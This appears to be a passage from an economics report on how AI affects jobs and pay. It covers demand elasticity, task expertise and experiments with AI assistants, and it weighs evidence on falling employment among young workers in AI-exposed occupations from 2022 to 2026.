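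The score also leaves out costs. In the task model, a firm uses a machine only if it is cheaper than the worker, but raters consider only whether AI could save time. Most scores also leave out how tasks depend on one another. Nordqvist notes that AI can prepare a plumber's quotation and schedule the visit, but someone still has to reach the pipe, repair it and take responsibility for the result. Because O*NET lists the tasks of existing jobs, the scores cannot include new tasks that AI may create. The Bureau expects fewer customer service representatives by 2035 but more web developers, although both occupations are exposed to AI.

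Workers in occupations with low exposure scores may still be affected. The ILO found that skills and career moves tend to link highly exposed occupations to many others, while manual, care and craft occupations have fewer such links. Any indirect effects are therefore more likely to reach other office workers than carers or craft workers.

Earlier technology scores, measures of routine work and pay together account for 61 to 73 per cent of the variation in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings. Occupations with high scores are mostly office occupations, so the effects of anything else that changes demand for office work, such as higher interest rates or a reversal of pandemic hiring, can be mistaken for effects of AI.

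## Which workers gain when AI does part of a job

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) argue that automation reduces demand for workers less when it covers a narrow set of their tasks. Demand for telephone operators collapsed after automatic switching took over nearly all their work, whereas software that fills in expense claims takes over only a small part of an academic economist's job. Most occupations contain some tasks that AI can do and some it can't. Whether workers in them gain depends partly on how much more of their work customers buy once it is cheaper, and partly on who is able to do the remaining tasks.

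### How much more customers buy

The economist James Bessen argues that whether automation raises or lowers employment in an industry depends on demand for the product. Suppose 1,000 translators translate a million pages a year, and AI halves the labour each page takes.

| Growth in sales | Pages a year | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 million | 500 |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 750 |
| 100% | 2.0 million | 1,000 |
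| 150% | 2.5 million | 1,250 |

As in the earlier bookkeeping example, employment grows only if sales more than double. Sales growth depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If wages are the only cost and competition makes firms pass on the saving, the price of a page halves, and sales double if the elasticity is 1. If wages are 60 per cent of the cost, the price falls by 30 per cent, and sales double only if the elasticity is about 1.9. Partial automation is therefore more likely to cost jobs where labour is a small part of the price.

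Bessen's best-known example is cotton cloth. Over the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard, yet the number of American factory weavers grew. Cloth had been expensive, and people bought far more of it as the price fell. Once most households had plenty, further price cuts brought few extra sales, and the same kind of technical progress that had added jobs for decades began to reduce them.

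As cash machines spread in the United States, the average number of tellers in an urban bank branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run and regulators relaxed the limits on opening them, so banks increased the number of urban branches by about 43 per cent. Together, these changes imply a fall of only about 7 per cent in the number of urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93). Nationally, the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

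By 2024 only about 350,000 tellers were left. Cash machines had taken over one task within a visit to the bank, but banking by phone made many visits unnecessary, and banks closed branches. The growth in teller jobs up to 2010, often cited as reassuring evidence about automation, shows that an occupation can survive losing a task, but not that it will survive the next technology.

About two-thirds of American radiology departments now use AI, according to figures cited in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026). The number of radiologists still grew by 23.2 per cent between 2016 and 2024, compared with an average of 9.8 per cent for all occupations. Their pay grew by 30.1 per cent, less than the average of 36.9 per cent. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had urged the field to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to replace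 them within five years.

Althoff and Reichardt suggest that AI has made radiologists' work easier, which would let more people do it and hold down pay. That is doubtful for these years, because a radiologist needs a medical degree and years of specialist training whatever the software can do. Rising demand for scans seems a more likely reason for the growth in jobs. The forecast that radiologists would be gone by 2021 was wrong, but the figures don't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI.

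### The expertise that the remaining tasks require

Computers had opposite effects on the pay of bookkeepers and stock clerks after 1980, although both lost routine tasks and the task model would therefore predict similar effects. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference by the tasks that were left. Software took over bookkeepers' simpler work, such as recording transactions, and left them with problems that require training. For stock clerks, it took over the more demanding work, such as calculating prices and checking goods against specifications, and left them to count, weigh and shelve.

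| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

(These counts come from census data and are not comparable with O*NET's 1.6 million bookkeeping clerks in 2024.)

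The theory makes two assumptions that the task model does not. First, an expert can do everything a novice can, but not the reverse. Second, each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over, so a firm can't hire one person for the hard tasks and a lower-paid person for the easy ones.

Suppose workers and tasks are ranked by expertise from 0 to 1, and machines can do every task up to 0.40 except some generic ones that anybody can do. In one occupation the hardest task ranks 0.45, so only the top 55 per cent of workers qualify. If machines advance to 0.50, only generic tasks are left in that occupation, so anyone can enter and pay falls to the level of other jobs that require no expertise. In a second occupation the hardest task ranks 0.80. The same advance removes only supporting tasks there, so its workers become more productive and better paid,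 while workers below 0.80 still can't enter. Autor and Thompson show that in this model automation always raises total output but leaves some workers worse off.

To test the theory, Autor and Thompson built a measure of expertise from the rarity of words. A task description scores highly if it uses words that are uncommon in everyday reading and specific to a field, such as engineering or plumbing. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid 16 log points more in 1980 and 31 more in 2018. Autor and Thompson then matched the tasks listed in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles with those in O*NET in 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. Proofreaders, for example, no longer had to place the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, which raised their average score, while dispatchers no longer rerouted telegraph circuits, which lowered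 theirs.

Across 303 occupations, pay rose relative to the average where simple tasks had disappeared or expert ones had been added, and fell where the reverse had happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank, though their pay did not fall. The results also held when Autor and Thompson predicted each occupation's change in expertise from its routine tasks in 1977, which makes it less likely that pay changes caused the task changes. These findings would help explain why wages in routine occupations did not fall consistently even as their employment declined.

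The measure works poorly for managers. Their tasks score low because the descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans", and among managers a higher score goes with lower pay. The explanation of falling employment is weaker than the explanation of pay. In the formal model, an occupation that still needs expertise keeps the workers whose level of expertise matches it, so automation does not reduce its employment. A simpler explanation for the loss of half a million bookkeeping jobs is that businesses did not want enough extra bookkeeping to make up for the time saved. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, but they acknowledge that it is plausible.

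Partial automation can also make the remaining tasks more valuable when one badly done task spoils the whole product. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies this idea, known as the O-ring model, to a worker with a fixed number of hours. Suppose a manager divides 40 hours equally between scheduling, hiring, planning and dealing with clients. If software does the scheduling just as well, each of the other tasks gets 13.3 hours instead of 10. Because doing each task better raises the value of the others, the combined gain can exceed the value of the hours saved.

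### Experiments with novices and experts

AI can also help people with tasks they continue to do. If it helps beginners more than experts, it narrows the differences between people in the same job. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30 per cent more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their work fell a little in quality. The software had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so its suggestions spread the better agents' methods to the rest.

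Noy and Zhang found the same pattern in professional writing. They gave 453 graduates tasks from their own occupations, such as drafting a press release or a short report, and let half of them use ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40 per cent, graders' ratings of quality rose by 18 per cent, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed.

In an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose some tasks that GPT-4 could do well and one that it could not. On the tasks it could do well, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43 per cent and those above average by 17 per cent. On the other task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Workers therefore also need the expertise to recognise when the AI is wrong.

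The evidence on programmers is more mixed. Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering 4,867 developers and found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Less experienced developers gained more. In 2025, the research organisation METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI in projects they already knew well. METR's follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but the estimate was unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

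In some settings the stronger performers gain more. Otis and colleagues tested an AI business adviser in an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. It had no clear effect on average, but owners who were already doing well improved their results by roughly 15 per cent, while struggling owners did about 8 per cent worse. Good judgement matters more here than in customer support, because a business owner has to decide what to ask and which advice to follow, whereas a support agent receives a suggested reply to a specific complaint.

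Most of these experiments used AI models from 2020 to 2023, and their results may not apply to current ones. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) offers a reason, using a model in which the effect on inequality depends on workers' skills relative to the technology's. In many cases, inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves. An assistant as good as an average agent mostly helps those below average, but a better one can change the work of the best agents too.

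One recent result does agree with the early ones. In a 2026 randomised experiment, Cruces and colleagues found larger gains for participants with less education than for those with more.

Workers who produce more with AI may also learn less. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them early in their careers, to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, and they scored 50 per cent on a later test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The experiment was small and involved only one short session, so it cannot show whether novices who use AI for years end up less skilled.

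The experiments are also limited because they give everyone in the treatment group access to AI and often some training, as Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. Outside experiments, people with better-paid office jobs use AI more, and in one survey managers used it almost twice as much as front-line staff. AI could therefore narrow differences among its users while widening those between users and everyone else.

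Experiments also do not measure what happens to pay once everyone in an occupation has the tool. If novices become nearly as good as experts, employers have more people to choose from, and experts' pay advantage may shrink. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger note that most discussion of generative AI and wages concerns the demand for labour, which leaves out this effect on supply. Estimating this effect requires a model of the whole labour market.

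### Different skills in the same occupation

In the model of Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, people in the same occupation are good at different parts of it. When AI takes over a task, everyone in the occupation spends more time on the rest. For someone who stays, the change in pay is

change in log pay = change common to the occupation + a × (skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

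Here a is the share of working time that the automated task used to take, and skills are in log units. Suppose document review takes a fifth of lawyers' time. One lawyer is 50 log points better at it than at the rest of the job, and another is 50 log points better at the rest. If the common change is zero, the first lawyer loses 10 log points of pay (0.2 × 50) and the second gains 10. Both keep their jobs and their average pay does not change, so statistics on the occupation's employment and average pay would show no effect of AI.

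No survey records how good each person is at each task. Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 kinds and inferred people's skills from the jobs they chose and their pay, using an American survey that has followed the same people since 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a programmer and an economist, their pay as a programmer reveals their skill at coding, and their pay as an economist then helps to reveal their skill at writing.

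In a simulation where AI completely automated the processing and analysis of records, a large part of many office jobs, average pay in the most exposed occupations rose, but the people who had been working in them lost on average. Average pay rose because the workforce changed. People who had chosen the work because they were good with records left for worse-paid jobs, and people who had been kept out by the record-keeping moved in. The newcomers gained the most, but those who stayed also gained because they could spend more time on customers and coordination.

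These results depend on prices staying fixed however much an occupation produces, which removes the effect Bessen emphasises. Workers in the model can also change occupation freely. Only 18 per cent of them remain in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 per cent in the data, so the model probably exaggerates the gains of people who switch.

In a 2026 revision, Freund and Mann let prices adjust and assume that AI automates part of every task according to its exposure score. They find that moderate exposure benefits workers on average because AI frees them to concentrate on what they do best, while high exposure harms them because AI takes over that work. People who stay in highly exposed occupations now have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Some of those who lose are trapped, because the other jobs they would probably take have lost value for the same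 reason. Low earners do slightly better than high earners. Outcomes vary widely within an occupation in both versions, but the versions differ on whether workers who stay are generally safe.

### AI that makes tasks easier

In Freund and Mann's model, AI takes tasks away from workers. In Althoff and Reichardt's, it can also make workers faster at a task or make the task easier, which they call simplification. They estimate that a worker who falls one point short of a task's requirement in one skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, is 4.3 per cent less productive at it. If AI lowers the requirement by a point, that worker becomes as productive as a fully qualified colleague, who gains nothing from the change.

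Language models estimated how far AI could speed up, automate or simplify each task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The table gives the long-run effects on American wages.

| | Average wage | Ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | +28% | −24% |
| Moderate progress, with costs of adopting AI | +0.3% | −15% |
| Slow progress | | −13% |
| Rapid progress | | −33% |

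A fall of 24 per cent means that if high earners made five times as much as low earners before, they would make 3.8 times as much afterwards. Simplification causes this narrowing, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Faster work raises average wages by 22 per cent and automation raises them by 8 per cent, while simplification lowers them by about 3 per cent. This is because people in the model build skills by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them, so easier tasks leave them less skilled. The loss might be larger if employers also hired fewer beginners, which the model does not include.

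Pay and employment often move in opposite directions, as in Autor and Thompson's theory. Science, architecture and engineering gain the most workers and have the largest falls in average pay, because more people can do the work. Telemarketing shrinks because AI can automate all 12 of its tasks, leaving little to simplify.

The forecast of higher wages depends heavily on how easily people adopt AI. In the version of the model where adapting to AI reduces a worker's output by 22 to 28 per cent, with the largest loss for the slowest learners, almost the entire gain in average wages disappears. Althoff and Reichardt inferred these losses from how many people used AI at work in 2024, so the estimates may be too high for later years. The finding on inequality is less sensitive to these losses, but it relies on language models' ratings of how much AI simplifies each task, and ratings often differ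 between models. The economic model also leaves out unemployment and income from capital.

The two models disagree about social skills. Freund and Mann find that they become more valuable, because AI automates information processing and leaves people to deal with one another. Althoff and Reichardt find that social and especially verbal skills lose value, because AI helps people who lack them do work that requires them. The models differ on whether AI only replaces the work around a conversation with a client or also coaches a less capable person through the conversation itself, as the support agents' assistant did. Both find that manual skills keep their value comparatively well.

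### Productivity without automation

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two models with no capital, so AI never takes over a task and is only a tool for people. AI can still increase inequality in this setting.

In the first model, using AI well requires special expertise, and that expertise becomes useful in more tasks as AI improves. If few people have it, they capture much of the benefit. Productivity rises more and inequality rises less when more people have it, much as a growing supply of graduates held down the college premium in the two-group model.

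In the second model, AI tools change which tasks people can do with the skills they have, and workers then move to the work that pays best. Productivity depends most on tasks that have too few people, because shortages there delay the rest of the work, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A hospital, for example, might have plenty of staff who can write up notes but few who can interpret scans. A tool that lets more of them interpret scans removes the bottleneck and relieves the crowding, whereas one that lets still more people write notes adds little to output and lowers the pay of existing note-writers. Better AI can therefore raise productivity while either increasing or reducing inequality.

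Agrawal and colleagues conclude that education and training help determine who benefits. This follows partly from their models, in which only people's skills can limit what AI adds. If firms could also use the AI to replace the note-writers, training more people to use it would protect fewer note-writers.

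## Employment in AI-exposed occupations, 2022–2026

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in a large sample of American firms grew even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But in those occupations, employment of people in their early twenties fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed records from the payroll company ADP to reach these findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which they released in August 2025 and revised a year later.

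ADP runs the payroll of firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. The study used data from firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in each month. Occupations were sorted into fifths by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, software developers, customer service representatives and receptionists. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers, home health aides and warehouse labourers.

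### The gap among young workers

Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. There was therefore no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The changes were very different among workers aged 22 to 25.

| Workers aged 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Two most exposed fifths of occupations | −11% |
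| Other three fifths | +10% |
| All occupations | −2% |

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as in other occupations, there would have been 110. Since 89 is 19 per cent less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a shortfall of 19 per cent. About half of the shortfall is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that did not happen. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent, according to the team's summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

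Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the totals.

### Fewer hires

Since 2022, hiring and departures have both fallen at American firms at every level of AI exposure. Among young workers, hiring fell further in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, while departures fell at least as much. The gap in young workers' employment between these occupations therefore comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

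A general slowdown in hiring would also affect young workers first. If a firm that hires graduates only at age 22 stops hiring, after four years it will have no staff under 26, even if nobody leaves. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and employment at ages 22 to 25 depends heavily on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap at ages 18 to 21 and in occupations where few workers have degrees. These checks make a hiring slowdown a less likely explanation but do not rule it out.

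Government data confirm the fall in hiring. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) of the US Census Bureau used records linking workers to employers to compare combinations of industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, hiring of people aged 22 to 24 fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, and their employment fell by 12 per cent over the next ten quarters. The records are independent of ADP's, but they do not identify occupations, so they cannot show whether the missing hires would have done work that AI can do.

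### Software developers and customer service

The decline among young workers includes software developers and customer service representatives, the two examples in a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Developers also had other problems. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and a 2022 change in American tax law stopped firms from immediately deducting the full cost of developing software. But a slump in the technology industry cannot account for most of the overall gap for young workers in the ADP comparison. Removing all computer occupations leaves that gap almost unchanged, and removing technology firms reduces it by only about 3 percentage points.

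After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers, though the difference later narrowed. Demand for young developers may still have fallen, because the group's average pay would rise if firms mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

In the experiment by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped inexperienced customer service agents most. There could still be fewer jobs for beginners, because if agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour and the number of problems stays the same, the employer needs 13 per cent fewer hours of work. In recent records of Claude use, customer service representatives are among the occupations in which people most often hand the whole task over to AI.

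### Replacing tasks and helping with them

If AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment, the fall should be largest in occupations where AI does the work itself. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took three measures for each occupation from the Anthropic Economic Index: how much people use Claude for the occupation's tasks, how often they hand the task over to Claude, and how often they work on it together with Claude. The researchers then estimated how each measure was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

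Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automative use, but it had no clear relationship with complementary use. The link with automative use weakened steadily with age and was close to zero for people over 40. Among workers aged 41 to 49, growth was about 2 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use. Claude data from September 2025 to April 2026 gave similar results.

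Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the better evidence that AI plays a part. But occupations with different kinds of AI use also differ in other ways. Registered nurses rank high on complementary use in the first set of data, for example, but demand for them depends on much besides AI. Similarly, a task that someone can hand over to Claude in one instruction may also be easy to send to a contractor abroad.

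Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell most steeply, by about 19 per cent, in the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce. These states are likely to have many technology firms too, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between kinds of use.

### Adjusting for other causes

The 19 per cent figure compares the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three. A more detailed analysis compares only the most exposed fifth with the least exposed. The table shows the difference in employment growth between these two groups for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points. Fewer firms have records going back to 2018, but their data make it possible to check earlier trends.

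| Adjusted for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

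Adjusting for education halves the gap in the main sample and leaves it only marginally significant. With all three adjustments, the gap is 8 points and no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of 3, so the result is compatible with both the full unadjusted gap and no gap.

Exposed occupations are mostly graduate occupations, while no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates. If something unrelated to AI has reduced demand for young graduates, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But AI may reduce demand for graduates because it can reproduce what they learned from textbooks and lectures. In that case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. Bengali and colleagues found that demand for graduates had been weakening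 for years before ChatGPT, which is a reason not to rely on the larger estimate alone.

Comparing occupations with similar levels of education does not settle whether AI reduced young people's employment. In occupations where more than 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent have degrees, employment among people up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. Problems specific to university graduates cannot explain that difference, but exposed work that does not require a degree includes much routine office work, which had been declining for decades.

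### Trends before ChatGPT

Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed occupations, and by mid-2020 it was about 13 percentage points above its 2018–19 level. This relative employment was back to its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and then fell another 17 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have ended in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that. This is reasonable if 2018–19 was normal. However, the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. Exposed occupations lost ground at about 5 points a year between mid-2020 and November 2022, and slightly more slowly after that.

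Interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, are another possible cause. In Frank and colleagues' study of unemployment claims, the effect of AI exposure was no longer significant after accounting for rates. Using a separate measure of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, the Stanford team found that the occupations most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

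The second argument is more convincing. The sensitivity measure is based on interest rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected goods production. The 2022 rate increases may have affected office work more, particularly at technology firms that relied on cheap financing.

### Comparisons inside firms

Another test compares occupations within the same firm in the same month, which controls for anything that affects the whole firm, such as falling sales. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that on this comparison the decline in young people's employment became clear only in 2024, and concluded that at least part of the earlier decline had causes other than AI. By October 2025 the gap within firms had reached about 16 per cent.

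That estimate shrank in the version released in August 2026, after the team matched occupations to exposure scores more accurately and filled in missing occupation codes. For young workers in the most exposed fifth, the gap within firms in June 2026 was about 7 per cent. Under the original study's stricter rules on firm size, the gap was about 5 per cent and not statistically significant, compared with nearly 12 per cent in the first release.

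The estimate for the second most exposed fifth was more stable, at 11 to 13 log points. This group, which includes lawyers, financial analysts and many managers, shows a larger decline than the most exposed fifth, although an effect of AI should normally be largest where exposure is greatest. Errors in the exposure scores could be one reason. These scores differ most for highly exposed work, and a small change in score can move an occupation from one fifth to another.

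### How well ADP's clients represent the country

ADP's sample has a larger share of large firms and manufacturers than the American economy, and a smaller share of shops, hotels and restaurants. It includes only firms that survived the whole period, and their employment grew about twice as fast as the national total. Job titles are missing for roughly 30 per cent of workers. The researchers filled many of these gaps with the same person's title from another month. Without this step, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations falls by 8 per cent instead of 12.

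National survey data show a much smaller gap than the ADP sample. In the ADP sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, it fell by 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. One part of the economy accounts for most of the difference between the two datasets.

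| Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, 2022–24, in percentage points | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree about the offices where AI is discussed most. In the national survey, schools, hospitals and public bodies employed more young people in exposed occupations, perhaps including some who would once have joined a bank or a consultancy. Part of the difference comes from the survey's weights, which the Census Bureau changed in 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. Without weights, the national gap is about 5 points overall, and the positive gap in education, health and public administration is less than half as large.

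Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the gap may be specific to their sample and warn against applying it to the whole economy. They describe their results as "descriptive facts", not estimates of AI's causal effect.

### Recent graduates

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for higher unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They used Current Population Survey data up to August 2026. Unemployment in this group is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

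Researchers found no unusual rise in young graduates' unemployment, and no significant increase relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. The official rate excludes people who want a job but have not recently looked for one. Including them raised young graduates' unemployment by nearly 2 percentage points but still showed no significant increase in 2026.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that graduates with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) measured each subject's exposure by combining the exposure scores of the occupations its recent graduates had typically entered. A graduate in an exposed subject who works in a shop therefore still counts as exposed,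 whereas a study of occupations would count the same person among shop workers.

Both studies can be right. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a 5-point fall in that group's employment rate lowers the rate for all graduates by only 1 point. The Current Population Survey includes too few recent graduates to detect such a small change reliably. Graduates who take worse-paid jobs also don't raise the unemployment rate.

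The Economist reached a similar conclusion to the Census study using universities' surveys of their graduates. Between 2022 and 2024, the full-time employment rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points in the least exposed subjects, such as education and civil engineering, but graduates in more exposed subjects did markedly worse. However, the most exposed subjects include computer science and computer engineering, so a slump in technology hiring would affect many of the same graduates.

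Among recent graduates as a whole, the share in jobs that do not require a degree has risen only slightly over the past three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. On SIEPR's figures, their unemployment rate has risen more, by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6 per cent in early 2026. Fairlie and Wu's result does not contradict this increase, because they asked whether recent graduates fared unusually in the summer of 2026 compared with the previous four years and with other groups.

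### Firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is more direct. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger made this comparison using American résumés and job advertisements, and found that firms using generative AI hired fewer people into junior positions.

Danish records allow a closer look because the government asks firms about their use of AI and registers every wage payment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) of Denmark's central bank followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, then compared its later departure from that trend with that of similar firms that did not use AI.

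| Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Employment by late 2025, compared with their earlier path |
|---|---|
| All adopters | −11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff | about −15% |
| Larger adopters | No significant change |
| AI-exposed occupations at adopters | −25% |
| Other occupations at adopters | −7% |

As in the ADP data, firms mainly reduced hiring rather than dismissing people, young graduates were affected most, and wages did not respond. Larger adopters kept total employment on its earlier trend but moved jobs from exposed occupations to others. This helps reconcile the Danish results with those from ADP, whose clients are larger than average. The shift within large firms would appear in data on exposed occupations but not in data on total employment.

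It is less clear that AI caused the decline at small firms. About half of the adopters said that AI had not yet been profitable, which is surprising if it was already doing the work of a seventh of a small firm's staff. Some firms may also have tried AI because they already planned to limit hiring. Two years is a short time to estimate a firm's trend, particularly during the recovery from the pandemic. If adopters had grown unusually fast in those years, a return to ordinary growth would look like a steadily widening shortfall. Bonin and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect.

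They also found that Danish industries with high exposure lost employment relative to other industries, but firms that had adopted AI accounted for only about a quarter of this loss. The other three-quarters arose because these industries had more shrinking firms of every kind. Some of those firms may have lost business to rivals that used AI, as happened with robots in France. Apart from that, most of the decline had little to do with AI, so comparisons based on exposure can be misleading.

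*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier Danish study, linked surveys of chatbot use to government records and found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in 11 exposed occupations. This may not contradict the central bank's study, because a firm can hire fewer beginners without changing its existing employees' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's data also end in 2024, while Bonin and colleagues found that the shortfall at adopters grew from 6 per cent after two years to 11 per cent by late 2025.

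### Missing jobs and low unemployment

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US calculated this shortfall, which Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*.

White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below its earlier trend. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have added if the trend had continued. The trend comes from years when the workforce was growing faster, so a shortage of workers may explain part of the gap. It cannot explain all of it, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic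 hiring boom as possible causes.

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, the lowest since January 2025, even though the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. Economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) attributes the combination of low unemployment and job losses to a shrinking labour force. The number of people working or looking for work fell by 178,000 in November and by 1 million over the year.

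The monthly change in the labour force means little, since the labour force had grown by 421,000 in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The annual change is more informative. The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million over the year, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). This drop is almost as large as the fall in the labour force, so the number of people in work hardly changed. Economists whom Carbonaro quotes attribute the smaller labour force to ageing and lower immigration.

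Average hourly pay grew by 3.0 per cent over the year, its slowest rate since May 2021, while prices rose by about 3.7 per cent. A shortage of workers alone should make pay rise quickly, so the combination of fewer workers and falling real pay suggests that demand for labour has weakened as well, although pay often lags behind when inflation picks up. These figures do not show that AI is the cause.

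Low unemployment also does not show that young workers in exposed occupations are doing well. In the ADP sample, total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2 per cent, because more young people were employed in other occupations. This age group makes up less than a tenth of workers, so a fall of that size would lower total employment by less than 0.2 per cent, which would be hard to see in national figures.

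### Where the results conflict

Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), reached a different conclusion from the Stanford team about remote work. Using online career profiles and job advertisements, they found that AI exposure explained much less of the fall in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. New employees may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make beginners less attractive to hire.

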